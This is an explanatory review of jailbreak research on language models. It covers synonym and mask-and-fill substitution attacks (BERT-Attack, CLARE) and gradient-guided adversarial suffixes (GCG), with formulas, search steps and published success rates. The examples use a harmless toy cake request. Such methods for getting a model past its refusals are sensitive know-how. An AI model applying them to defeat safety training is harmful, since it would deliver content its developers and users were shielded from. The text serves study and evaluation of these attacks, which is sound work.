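# Word-level and token-level perturbation in jailbreak attacks on language models

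## Words, tokens and masked language models in attacks on safety training

A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained language model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Language models first learn from text to predict missing or following text. Developers then train them to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. In many jailbreaks, the user asks the model to play a character or claims to need the answer for research. The jailbreaks covered here work on individual words or tokens, the units of text that a model reads. Some replace, insert or delete words in the refused request. Others search over tokens and often produce strings that no person would write.

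### Why safety training leaves gaps

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, defined a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic response to a prompt P, which the model would refuse, by submitting a modified prompt P′. To succeed, P′ must keep the attack intent, which is what P asked for. Suppose a toy model refuses to explain how to bake cakes, and P is "How do I bake a cake?" If P′ is "How do I cut a cake?", the model may well answer, but the attack has failed because the answer does not explain baking. Wei and colleagues therefore sorted outcomes into refusals, on-topic answers to P, and unclear cases, in which the reply did not address what P asked.

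Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why attacks on safety training succeed. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. The second, mismatched generalisation, is more relevant to changes of wording. A model learns its general abilities from a far larger and more varied body of text than its safety training covers, so it can understand a request in a form that it never learned to refuse. One of their examples is replacing a sensitive word with a synonym. They used both ideas to design attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, which succeeded on over 96% of the prompts they evaluated, including all 32 in a set drawn from the developers' safety tests. Those models are now old, but *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) combined attack techniques that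 models withstand individually and reported that mismatched generalisation persists.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared safety-trained models with their base versions and found that they differed mostly in the probabilities of the first few output tokens. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of requests, but when Qi and colleagues forced its replies to begin with a refusal phrase, the figure fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Similarly, a safety-trained model that has produced a few compliant tokens tends to keep complying, which is why many token searches aim only for an agreeable first phrase. Qi and colleagues could extend the effect of safety training beyond the first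 few tokens by training on replies that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. This improved robustness against some common attacks, but *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow.

### From text to tokens

A model does not receive words. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into entries from a fixed vocabulary and converts each entry to a number. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer summary*, documentation from a company that maintains widely used language-model software, shows the result for a harmless sentence. The tokeniser of BERT, a model described below, turns "I have a new GPU!" into seven tokens:

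i · have · a · new · gp · ##u · !

Four of the five words are in the vocabulary and remain whole. The tokenizer splits "GPU", which is not in the vocabulary, into two pieces, and the "##" means the second piece attaches to the first without a space.

Byte pair encoding, the most common scheme, builds the vocabulary by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the adjacent pair that occurs most often. Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms* works through a tiny corpus in which "hug" occurs 10 times, "pug" 5, "pun" 12, "bun" 4 and "hugs" 5. The pair "ug" occurs 20 times, more than any other, so it becomes a token first. "Un" is next, with 16. Merging continues until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, which is 50,257 entries for GPT-2, and by then common words are single tokens while rare ones are still split into several.

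Replacing one word in a prompt may change one token or several and may lengthen or shorten the token sequence, while replacing one token may change only part of a word. Models also use different tokenisers, so a string built token by token on one model may divide differently on another.

### Predicting a hidden token

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) at Google introduced BERT, the best-known masked language model. During training, the program picks 15% of the tokens in a text at random, and BERT has to predict the originals from the text on both sides. If the program picks "hairy" in "my dog is hairy", it replaces the word with a blank marker 80% of the time, replaces it with a random word 10% of the time ("my dog is apple"), and leaves it unchanged the remaining 10%. Because any visible word might be a random replacement, BERT has to keep a usable representation of every position.

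GPT-type chat models are causal language models, which predict each token using only the tokens before it. To fill the blank in "How do I ___ a cake?", a causal model can use only "How do I", which almost any verb could follow. A masked model can also use "a cake", which makes verbs such as "bake", "make", "cut" and "decorate" more likely.

Both kinds turn scores into probabilities in the same way, and Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, write it as one formula, known as the softmax:

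$$P_\theta(x_p \mid \mathbf{x}_g) = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{h}^\top \mathbf{W}_{x_p} / \tau)}{\sum_{v \in V} \exp(\mathbf{h}^\top \mathbf{W}_{v} / \tau)}$$

Here $x_p$ is the token to predict and $\mathbf{x}_g$ the given tokens. A masked model uses given tokens on both sides of $x_p$, while a causal model uses only those on the left. The model, with weights $\theta$, condenses the given tokens into a list of numbers $\mathbf{h}$. Each entry $v$ in the vocabulary $V$ has its own list $\mathbf{W}_v$, and the dot product of the two lists is that entry's score. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the probabilities favour high scores. If the vocabulary held only "make", "cut" and "knit", with scores of 2, 1 and 0 and a temperature of 1, the exponentials would be 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

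To find replacements for any word in a prompt, one can thus hide the word and take the entries to which a masked language model gives the highest probabilities. Infilling is the general name for hiding part of a text and letting a model fill the gap, which may be longer than a word. The formula measures only how well a word fits the sentence. In the toy figures, "make" and "cut" both fit the request to bake a cake, but only "make" keeps its intent. A method that must also preserve the meaning needs a further check.

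### Four questions that separate the methods

The published methods differ in many details, but the answers to four questions account for most of what matters in comparing them.

1. What unit does the method change? It may be a whole word, a single token or a longer stretch of text.
2. Where do the candidates come from? A synonym list, a masked language model and the target's entire vocabulary yield very different text.
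3. Does the change fall inside the request or outside it? "How do I make a cake?" is a change inside. The alternative is to leave the request as it stands and add a suffix, a string of tokens after it.
4. What signal guides the search? With white-box access, meaning access to the target's weights or internal values, an attacker can compute which changes would make an agreeable reply more probable. With black-box access there are only the target's replies.

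An attacker can get around the last restriction by building the prompt on one model, the source model, and then trying it on another, the target model. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call this a transfer attack, and use "direct attack" for cases where the source and target are the same. The success rate of one kind of attack does not indicate the success rate of the other.

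Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) adds a suffix to the request and uses gradients to choose single tokens for it from the whole vocabulary, whereas Perceived-importance Flatten (PiF) replaces tokens inside the request with candidates from a masked language model. Some methods combine several kinds of change. In *Activation-Guided Local Editing for Jailbreaking Attacks* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), one model first rewrites the whole request, and the method then swaps in synonyms and inserts extra tokens, guided by the target model's internal state. The success rate of such a combination is weak evidence of how much the word changes contribute unless the researchers also test the stages separately.

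### Two meanings of "token-level"

"Token-level", the label that papers most often use for these methods, is ambiguous. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) distinguish token-level jailbreaks, which optimise the input tokens and are often uninterpretable, from prompt-level jailbreaks, which use meaningful language, as in social engineering. In this first sense, a token-level attack is more or less a meaningless string produced by a search.

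In the second sense, the term covers any replacement of single tokens, including with synonyms. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (Najmuldeen and Mousavi, 2026) defines token-level attacks as searches over the input tokens that modify, insert or optimise individual tokens, a definition that would include synonym swaps. Wang and colleagues use both senses in one paper. They say that token-level attacks often add meaningless suffixes, and later that their own synonym substitution operates at the token level.

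Papers therefore classify some methods differently. Wang and colleagues list PiF among the token-level attacks, while Lin and colleagues, who devised it, give it a category of its own, although it works by replacing tokens with synonyms. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) classes both PAIR and GCG as token-level. But PAIR has one model write readable prompts for another, and Chao and colleagues, who devised it, present it as the opposite of a token-level attack. So a claim such as "token-level attacks are easy to detect" may be true of meaningless suffixes but false of synonym swaps, and a reader has to check which the experiment included.

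From here on, word-level perturbation means replacing, inserting or deleting whole words, using candidates that fit the sentence or keep its meaning. Token-level perturbation means changing entries in the model's token sequence, whether or not the result is ordinary language. The two overlap when a word is a single token, and in those cases it is more informative to state which unit is changed and where the candidates come from than to use either label.

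### Success rates, judges and perplexity

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which a judge says that the target complied. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the common version as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\exists\, t \le K_i : J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\big]$$

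For each of $n$ requests $q_i$, the attacker gets up to $K_i$ replies $y_{it}$, and the request counts as a success if the judge $J$ passes any of them. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$, so an attack that works on 1% of attempts has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts.

The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open-weight models. Translating requests into languages with little training data succeeded in 96.0% of cases when the judge only checked for refusal phrases, but in 2.7% when a language model scored the replies for refusal, specificity and persuasiveness. Many of the supposed successes did not answer the request. The researchers reviewed 50 final replies from one target, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the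 request back into English. They also sent Llama 2 each request 100 times with no jailbreak. Every request succeeded at least once under the refusal-phrase rule, and half did under the model judge. A fair test of an attack that makes many attempts should give the unaltered request the same number of attempts.

Better judges exist. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on two datasets. The best, JADES, breaks the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each. It agreed with the human labels in 92.3% and 95.2% of cases. One of the datasets came from the same work as JADES, which may have helped it there, but it also led on the other. The JailbreakBench judge, which uses a model to give a single overall verdict, agreed in 85.5% of cases on the second dataset, but of the replies it counted as successful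 jailbreaks, human annotators had labelled more than a third as failures.

Perplexity concerns the prompt, and measures how badly a given language model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39, their average is 1.04, and the perplexity is $e^{1.04}$, about 2.8. Replacing the last token with an odd one of probability 0.001 raises the average to 2.42 and the perplexity to about 11.2. A string made up of such tokens has a far higher perplexity still. Perplexity filters rely on this to defend against attacks, rejecting prompts with high perplexity.

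A perplexity figure means little without the model and procedure used to calculate it. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* gives two values for GPT-2 Large on the same text, 19.44 and 16.44. The lower value comes from a calculation that gave the model more of the preceding text as context. The choice of tokeniser also affects the result. Perplexity is not well defined for masked models such as BERT, because the formula conditions each token only on earlier ones. A masked model may therefore produce a word that suits the text on both sides, but a filter's causal model may still assign that word a low probability because the words that make it fit come later.

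## Mask-and-fill attacks on text classifiers (BERT-Attack and its relatives)

Before anyone used masked language models against chat models, researchers used them to attack text classifiers, programs that give a text a label such as "positive" or "negative". The attack starts from a text $x$ that the classifier $f$ correctly labels $y$, and looks for a similar text $x'$ that it labels wrongly:

$$f(x') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{sim}(x, x') \ge \epsilon$$

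Researchers call such an $x'$ an adversarial example. The similarity score is a proxy for whether a human reader would still give $x'$ the label $y$, which is harder to check. Most of the dispute about these attacks is over how poor a proxy the score is.

### From synonym lists to infilling

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which swaps words for synonyms. It finds them with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, using a set built to place synonyms close together and antonyms far apart. From each word's 50 nearest neighbours, it drops any that are a different part of speech or that change the sentence's meaning too much. It measures that change with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns sentences into vectors for comparison. On a set of short film reviews, TextFooler cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from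 86.0% to 11.5% while changing about 17% of the words.

Static word embeddings and synonym lists offer the same substitutes for a word in every sentence. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example of "The restaurant service was poor", where a synonym list may replace "poor" with "broke". The paper's method, also called BAE, masks the word and takes BERT's 50 most probable fillers as candidate replacements. It can also insert a new token beside an existing one.

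*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020), the best-known mask-and-fill attack, appeared in the same month. It also takes its candidates from BERT, but it leaves the original word visible instead of masking it. Li and colleagues reasoned that if "cat" is masked in "I like the cat", "dog" fits just as well, whereas BERT's predictions for a visible "cat" should stay closer to its meaning. Leaving the words visible also saves time, because one pass through BERT yields candidates for every position.

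*Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) followed a few months later with CLARE. This attack can replace a token, insert one ("I recommend" becomes "I highly recommend"), or merge two neighbouring tokens into one, and each action fills one blank. Against a BERT classifier for news topics, CLARE succeeded on 79.1% of texts and changed 6.1% of their tokens. BERT-Attack succeeded on 63.4%, while TextFooler succeeded on 56.1% and changed 23.3% of tokens.

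Using a masked model to choose replacement words did not always make an attack stronger. When limited to replacing words, BAE reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy less than TextFooler did on four sentiment datasets. On Yelp reviews, for example, accuracy fell from 95% to 31% with BAE and to 27% with TextFooler. It fell to 12% when BAE could both replace a word and insert one next to it.

### How the attacks choose a word and a replacement

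The first step is to find the words on which the classifier most depends. TextFooler and BAE delete each word in turn and record how far the probability of the correct label falls:

$$I_i = p_f(y \mid x) - p_f(y \mid x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without word $i$. BERT-Attack replaces the word with a blank marker instead of deleting it. For both methods, the attacker needs the classifier's probabilities but not its weights. The ranking matters a great deal. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy on the film reviews fell only to 68.3%.

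Next come the candidates and the filter. CLARE's version combines them in one set, where $\tilde{x}$ is the text with a blank, $\tilde{x}_z$ the text with token $z$ in the blank, and $V$ the masked model's vocabulary:

$$\mathcal{Z} = \{\, z \in V : p_{\mathrm{MLM}}(z \mid \tilde{x}) > k, \;\; \mathrm{sim}(x, \tilde{x}_z) > \ell \,\}$$

The threshold $k$ filters out tokens that don't fit the context, and $\ell$ filters out those that change the sentence too much. From the remaining tokens, CLARE picks the one that makes the correct label least probable. TextFooler and BAE do the same when no candidate flips the label, but when some do, they pick the one of those with the highest similarity score. CLARE finds the best edit at every position first, then applies the most damaging edits until the label changes, so it has no separate ranking step.

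Take the review "A gripping film with good acting", which an imaginary classifier rates positive with probability 0.94. Without "gripping" the probability is 0.71, without "good" 0.80, without "acting" 0.92 and without "film" 0.93. "Gripping" therefore has the highest importance, 0.23, followed by "good" with 0.14. The attack hides "gripping" and gets three candidates:

| Candidate | Probability from the masked model | Similarity to the original | Probability of "positive" |
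|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.14 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| tense | 0.06 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| silent | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.40 |

"Silent" would flip the label, but its similarity is below the limit of 0.80. "Tense" is the better of the other two candidates for the attacker, but it leaves the review positive at 0.66. The attack therefore keeps "tense" and moves on to "good", which it replaces with "decent". That word has a similarity of 0.88 and lowers the probability of a positive label to 0.44, so the classifier labels "A tense film with decent acting" negative. Most readers would still call the review favourable, though less warm, so the attack has exposed a real mistake.

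Both thresholds lower CLARE's success rate. When Li, Zhang and colleagues dropped the requirement that a token fit the context, the success rate on news texts rose from 79.1% to 95.7%, but the average perplexity of the altered texts rose from 86.0 to 162.8. Dropping the similarity requirement instead raised the success rate to 82.4%.

### Words that fit but change the meaning

Suppose the masked model's candidates for "good" had also included "bad". "A tense film with bad acting" is fluent. Its similarity score might be 0.90, since most of the sentence is the same, and the probability of "positive" might be 0.05. CLARE's rule would select "bad" because it lowers the probability of "positive" most. The rule in TextFooler and BAE would also select it, as the most similar of the candidates that flip the label. The attack would count as a success even though the classifier had correctly labeled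 the new sentence negative.

The central weakness of mask-and-fill attacks is that a word and its opposite usually fit a sentence equally well. The search makes this worse because it looks for words that lower the correct label's score, and words that reverse the sentiment do that.

Garg and Ramakrishnan recognized that a replacement could reverse a sentence's meaning, as when "the food was good" becomes "the food was bad", and relied on the sentence encoder to catch such cases. Their results cast doubt on that remedy. The version of BAE that both replaces and inserts words got higher similarity scores than replacement alone, yet human annotators identified the original sentiment less often. Li, Ma and colleagues used a dictionary to remove antonyms when attacking sentiment classifiers, but still reported that some candidates were antonyms or unrelated to the original word.

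Leaving the original word visible to BERT only partly improves the substitutes it suggests. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) lists candidates for the word "On" in one text. With the word hidden, BERT's suggestions include "following", "completed" and "contested". With it visible, they include the prepositions "around", "over" and "at", but also "pending" and "held".

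Mask-and-fill edits can change a sentence's meaning even without introducing an antonym. One sample result in the CLARE paper turns "nothing happened" into "nothing unexpected happened", which reads well but makes a different claim.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, measured how much the attacks depend on replacements that are not synonyms. They required every replacement to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original word in the synonym embedding. BERT-Attack's success rate on news texts fell from 79.4% to 20.7%, and BAE's from 14.3% to 0.3%. The embedding will have wrongly excluded some good replacements, but these errors alone are unlikely to explain such large drops.

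### What human readers made of the results

The papers that introduced these attacks reported favorable human evaluations. Jin and colleagues asked two judges per task to rate each text altered by TextFooler as similar to its original (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the average for film reviews was 0.91. Li, Ma and colleagues had three annotators label film reviews, and the annotators were 91% accurate on the originals and 85% on BERT-Attack's versions. However, *Elephant in the Room* (2020), a human evaluation that predates BERT-Attack, found that most of the attacks it covered fooled their targets but often produced unnatural text and did not properly preserve the label.

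Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, argued that the wording of the question had inflated the ratings, because two long passages that differ in a few words look "similar" even if those words reverse the meaning. They therefore highlighted the changed words and asked raters how much they agreed, from 1 to 5, that the changes "preserve the original meaning". For each pairing of attack and dataset, ten crowdworkers rated each of 100 successful examples. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack, an earlier synonym attack, averaged 2.70, both below the standard of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues had set. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Raters correctly distinguished real film reviews from TextFooler's versions 69.2% of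 the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

They then tightened TextFooler's limits until raters on average agreed that the meaning survived. This required a minimum similarity of 0.9 between words and 0.98 between sentences, along with a grammar check. Success rates on three review datasets fell from 85–93% to 5–14%. The word-similarity limit accounted for most of the fall. Without it, success on Yelp reviews rose from 5.3% to 74.6%.

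This also makes published success rates hard to compare. Li, Ma and colleagues reported that BERT-Attack reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy on news topics from 94.2% to 10.6%, a success rate of about 89%. Other researchers who ran the attack against BERT classifiers trained on the same dataset reported success rates of 79.4%, 63.4% and 29.9%. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported the last figure.

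Hauser and colleagues tested attacks that use masked models, which Morris and colleagues did not. Their raters judged single replacements on a scale from 1 to 7, either as word pairs alone or within a short stretch of text, with 100 replacements per attack in each form. In context, 24% of TextFooler's replacements scored above 5 ("somewhat agree" that the meaning is preserved), compared with 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of BAE's.

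From these shares they estimated how many successful attacks consist entirely of acceptable replacements. If a share $q$ of replacements is acceptable and an attack makes $i$ of them, the chance that all of them are acceptable is about $q^i$. For TextFooler, with $q = 0.24$, this chance is 5.8% for two replacements and 1.4% for three. Averaged over the number of words each attack changed, about 4% of TextFooler's successes met this standard, as did under 2% of BERT-Attack's and about 1% of BAE's. The standard is strict, since a film review can contain one badly chosen noun and still express the same verdict.

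A more direct test is whether readers still give the text its original label. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran this test with 378 people, using nine attacks and more than 3,000 original and altered reviews of up to 50 words. The table shows their results for four attacks alongside the average ratings that Hauser and colleagues obtained for replacements in context.

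| Attack | Source of candidates | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected alteration | Meaning kept, whole text (1–4) | Meaning kept, single replacement (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Synonym embedding | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 | 3.47 |
| BERT-Attack | BERT, word visible | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 | 2.55 |
| BAE | BERT, word hidden | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 | 1.85 |
| CLARE | RoBERTa (a successor to BERT), word hidden | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.7 | not tested |
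| Unaltered text | – | 88.8% | 21.4% | – | – |

With only two labels, 55.4% is close to chance. The two attacks that mask the original word were the worst at preserving the label, but readers suspected them less often than the other two, as one would expect when a model fills the gap with any word that fits. BERT-Attack, which leaves the original word visible, fell between these two and TextFooler in preserving both the label and the meaning.

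These figures are much worse than those in the original papers. Garg and Ramakrishnan reported that annotators recovered the sentiment of about 85% of BAE's texts. Part of the gap may come from sampling, because Dyrmishi and colleagues spread their examples over light and heavy edits, up to 40% of the words, instead of following each attack's usual mix. But they found no link between the number of changed words and whether readers kept the original label, so sampling is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The task probably matters as well for CLARE, which was originally tested by having people label news topics. Their labels were correct 68% of the time for altered texts and 71% for the originals. Replacing "live television" with "cable television" doesn't change the topic of a technology article, but changing one adjective can reverse the sentiment of a review.

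### Filling more than one token

A blank in BERT holds one token, so BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE can make several small edits to a sentence but cannot easily rephrase part of it. Using two adjacent blanks does not solve this, because a masked model predicts each one independently of what fills the other. It might complete "She moved to ___ ___" with "New Angeles", mixing "New York" and "Los Angeles".

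A rare word is harder to replace if the tokeniser splits it into pieces. BERT-Attack lists the top $K$ candidates for each of the word's $t$ pieces and ranks all $K^t$ combinations by perplexity. With 48 candidates per piece, a three-piece word has 110,592 combinations.

*GLARE* (Chi, Kim and colleagues, 2022) replaces the masked model with a version of GPT-2 trained for infilling. GPT-2 is a causal model, but here it receives the text on both sides of the gap before it generates the missing part one token at a time, so each new token can depend on those before it. GLARE hides up to three neighbouring tokens at a time, and the replacement may be up to three tokens longer or shorter than the original.

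GLARE's text was more fluent than CLARE's, but its edits were larger. On MNLI, a dataset in which the classifier must identify how two sentences relate, the average perplexity was 60.2 for GLARE and 82.7 for CLARE. GLARE succeeded less often, at 84.2% against 88.1%, and changed 18.8% of the words against 7.5%. On Yelp it changed more than half of them. Chi and colleagues claim better results than CLARE overall, but that claim is doubtful because several figures in their table for the single-word version of GLARE are identical to TextFooler's and look like a copying error. They also suggest that larger edits are less likely to be simple reversals such as "delicious" to "terrible". That is plausible, but they had no human readers check it, and replacing half the words in a passage can change its meaning in many other ways.

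### When the target is a chat model

Morris and colleagues describe an attack as a goal and a set of constraints. When the target is a classifier, the goal is a wrong label, and preserving the input's meaning is a constraint. A chat model has no label to flip, and its reply must still serve the attack's intent, so preserving the meaning becomes part of the goal.

The first problem is that the ranking step can select the word the request most needs. Suppose one deletes words from "How do I bake a cake?" and measures how likely the toy model is to refuse. Deleting "cake" probably has the largest effect, so "cake" ranks first. If a masked model then fills "How do I bake a ___?" with "potato", the toy model no longer refuses, but the prompt has also lost the attack intent. A judge that checks only for refusal phrases would record a success, much as the classifier attacks counted "bad acting"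 as one.

A jailbreak prompt doesn't have to pass as genuine to a human reader, as an altered film review does, because the person who sends it also wrote it. Its grammar can be clumsy as long as the target model can still interpret the request and no automatic filter rejects the prompt. However, the attacker often gets less feedback than in an attack on a classifier, because the model's replies alone don't include a label probability that would show whether an edit helped slightly.

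Masked models are still useful for suggesting words under these conditions, but the attack needs a different way to choose which words to change and which candidates to keep. PiF uses a masked model to replace the neutral tokens of a request. LatentBreak, a word-substitution attack guided by the target's internal state, was also tested with a masked model as the source of substitutes.

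## Gradient-guided token substitution in an added suffix (GCG)

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which adds a suffix to the request, usually of 20 tokens, and changes only that suffix. The attacks on classifiers instead edit the text itself and then have to check that its meaning has survived. GCG needs white-box access to a source model because it relies on gradients, which measure how the model's output would respond to small changes in the input. It has become the reference case for token-level search, and most later attacks compare their results with it.

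### Making an agreeable opening more probable

A request has many possible answers, and an attacker can't know in advance which one the model would give, so GCG searches for a suffix that makes the reply likely to begin with agreement. For the toy model that refuses questions about cake, the target opening would be "Sure, here is how to bake a cake". Qi and colleagues found that a model that has started this way tends to continue.

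Let $x$ be the request, $s$ the suffix and $y^\star$ the target opening, which has $H$ tokens. The loss, which the search tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(y^\star \mid x, s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(y^\star_i \mid x, s, y^\star_{<i})$$

If the toy model gives the three tokens of an opening probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.8, the whole opening has a probability of 0.004 and the loss is 5.52. A new suffix that raises the first probability to 0.05 and leaves the others unchanged lowers the loss to 3.91. Most of the loss comes from the first token, where a refusal and an agreement diverge.

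Zou and colleagues made the opening repeat the request to discourage suffixes that replace it with a different one. If the target were only "Sure", the search might find a suffix that amounts to "never mind, tell me a joke", and the model would agree to that instead. The repetition is the only part of the loss that helps preserve the original request, since it is computed only on the opening.

### Why the search needs gradients

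Llama 2 and Vicuna, the main models in the 2023 experiments, have vocabularies of 32,000 tokens, so there are about $10^{90}$ possible suffixes of 20 tokens. Improving an existing suffix one token at a time is more realistic, but testing every possible swap would still take 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 runs of the model to change one token.

Gradients give a cheap estimate of what each swap would do. The token at position $i$ enters the model as a list $e_i$ of 32,000 numbers, all zero except for a one at the entry for that token. The gradient of the loss with respect to this list has one number per vocabulary entry, and replacing token $a$ with token $b$ changes the loss by roughly

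$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_{i,b}} - \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_{i,a}}$$

One pass forwards and one backwards through the model produce this estimate for all 640,000 swaps. The estimate is crude, because it treats the loss as a straight line and a change of token is a large jump. GCG therefore uses it only to draw up a shortlist, and each step of the search goes as follows:

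1. Compute the gradients at all 20 positions.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens that the gradients favour most, which leaves 5,120 swaps.
3. Pick 512 of these swaps at random.
4. Run the model on the 512 resulting suffixes, calculate the true loss for each, and keep the best one.

Zou and colleagues repeated this for 500 steps, a total of 256,000 test runs. A single exhaustive step would need more than twice as many.

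Here is how one step might look for the toy model, with a suffix of two tokens and a current loss of 5.5:

| Position | Replacement | Loss estimated from the gradient | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lantern | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| 1 | seven | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| 2 | violin | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| 2 | Tuesday | 7.0 | not tested |

"Lantern" has the best gradient score, but it raises the loss when tested. GCG keeps "violin" and begins the next step from there. None of these words relates to cakes, and the loss does not measure whether a word fits the sentence. GCG's suffixes therefore read as gibberish, which perplexity filters catch easily.

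Much of the procedure comes from AutoPrompt, an earlier method that tests replacements at only one position per step, whereas GCG samples them at random from all positions. This small difference had a large effect when Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of test runs to make a model output an exact harmful string. GCG succeeded on 88% of strings with Vicuna-7B and 57% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt.

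### One suffix for many requests

Zou and colleagues also compiled AdvBench, a set of harmful strings and instructions that many later experiments use. When they searched for a separate suffix for each of 100 instructions, GCG succeeded on 99% of them against Vicuna-7B and 56% against Llama-2-7B-Chat. They counted any reasonable attempt to carry out the instruction as a success.

They then looked for a universal suffix, meaning one that works on many requests. The search sums the gradients and losses over several requests. It starts with one request and adds another each time the current suffix works on all those so far. A suffix optimised on 25 instructions worked on 98% of 100 new ones with Vicuna and 84% with Llama 2. On Llama 2, the universal suffix did better than the suffixes tailored to single requests, so the searches for those had probably often got stuck.

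### Agreement without an answer

GCG leaves the request unchanged and adds a meaningless suffix. A human reader would have no doubt about what the prompt asks for, but the model's reply may still be about something else.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, optimised universal suffixes on 25 harmful requests for each of three models. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B did not refuse, but they wrote about unrelated topics such as Marvel characters and fitness tips. Their replies averaged 0.049 and 0.026 on a classifier that scores harmful and relevant content from 0 to 1. In the cake example, the prompt would still contain "How do I bake a cake?" in full, but the model would explain how to knit. This is close to the failure that Zou and colleagues had tried to prevent, and a judge that checks only for refusal phrases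 would count it as a success. The same attack on Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.281 on new requests, so the suffixes do not always make the model ignore the request.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed comparison of judges for GCG in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*. They attacked two small models and GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, using AdvBench and a set of requests for harmful code. They ran every attack ten times from different random starting points. One judge checked for refusal phrases, and the other, GPT-4o, assessed whether the reply would help someone do harm.

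| Model | Requests | Success by refusal phrases | Success by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AdvBench | 93.3% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Code | 92.7% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AdvBench | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Code | 80.6% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | AdvBench | – | 4.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Code | – | 12.3% |

GPT-OSS-20B has no figure for refusal phrases because it writes out its reasoning first and rarely uses the stock phrases there, so the rule doesn't work for it. Even the figures from the GPT-4o judge may be too high. The instructions Tan and colleagues printed for this judge include the reply but not the request, so it could not check whether a harmful reply answered the request.

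Other models show the same gap. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) tests the original GCG on 22 requests. With Gemma-2-2B, the success rate was 36.4% by phrase matching and 13.6% by the classifier from HarmBench, a standard set of jailbreak tests. With Qwen3-1.7B, the rates were 100% and 50%.

A lower loss also doesn't guarantee more useful answers. Tan and colleagues tried a variant, T-GCG, that sometimes accepts a slightly worse suffix to escape dead ends. On Llama-3.2-1B, its better setting raised the success rate from 68.7% to 73.6% when measured by the absence of refusal phrases, but lowered it from 39.9% to 37.8% when judged by GPT-4o. Neither change is clearly larger than the variation between runs.

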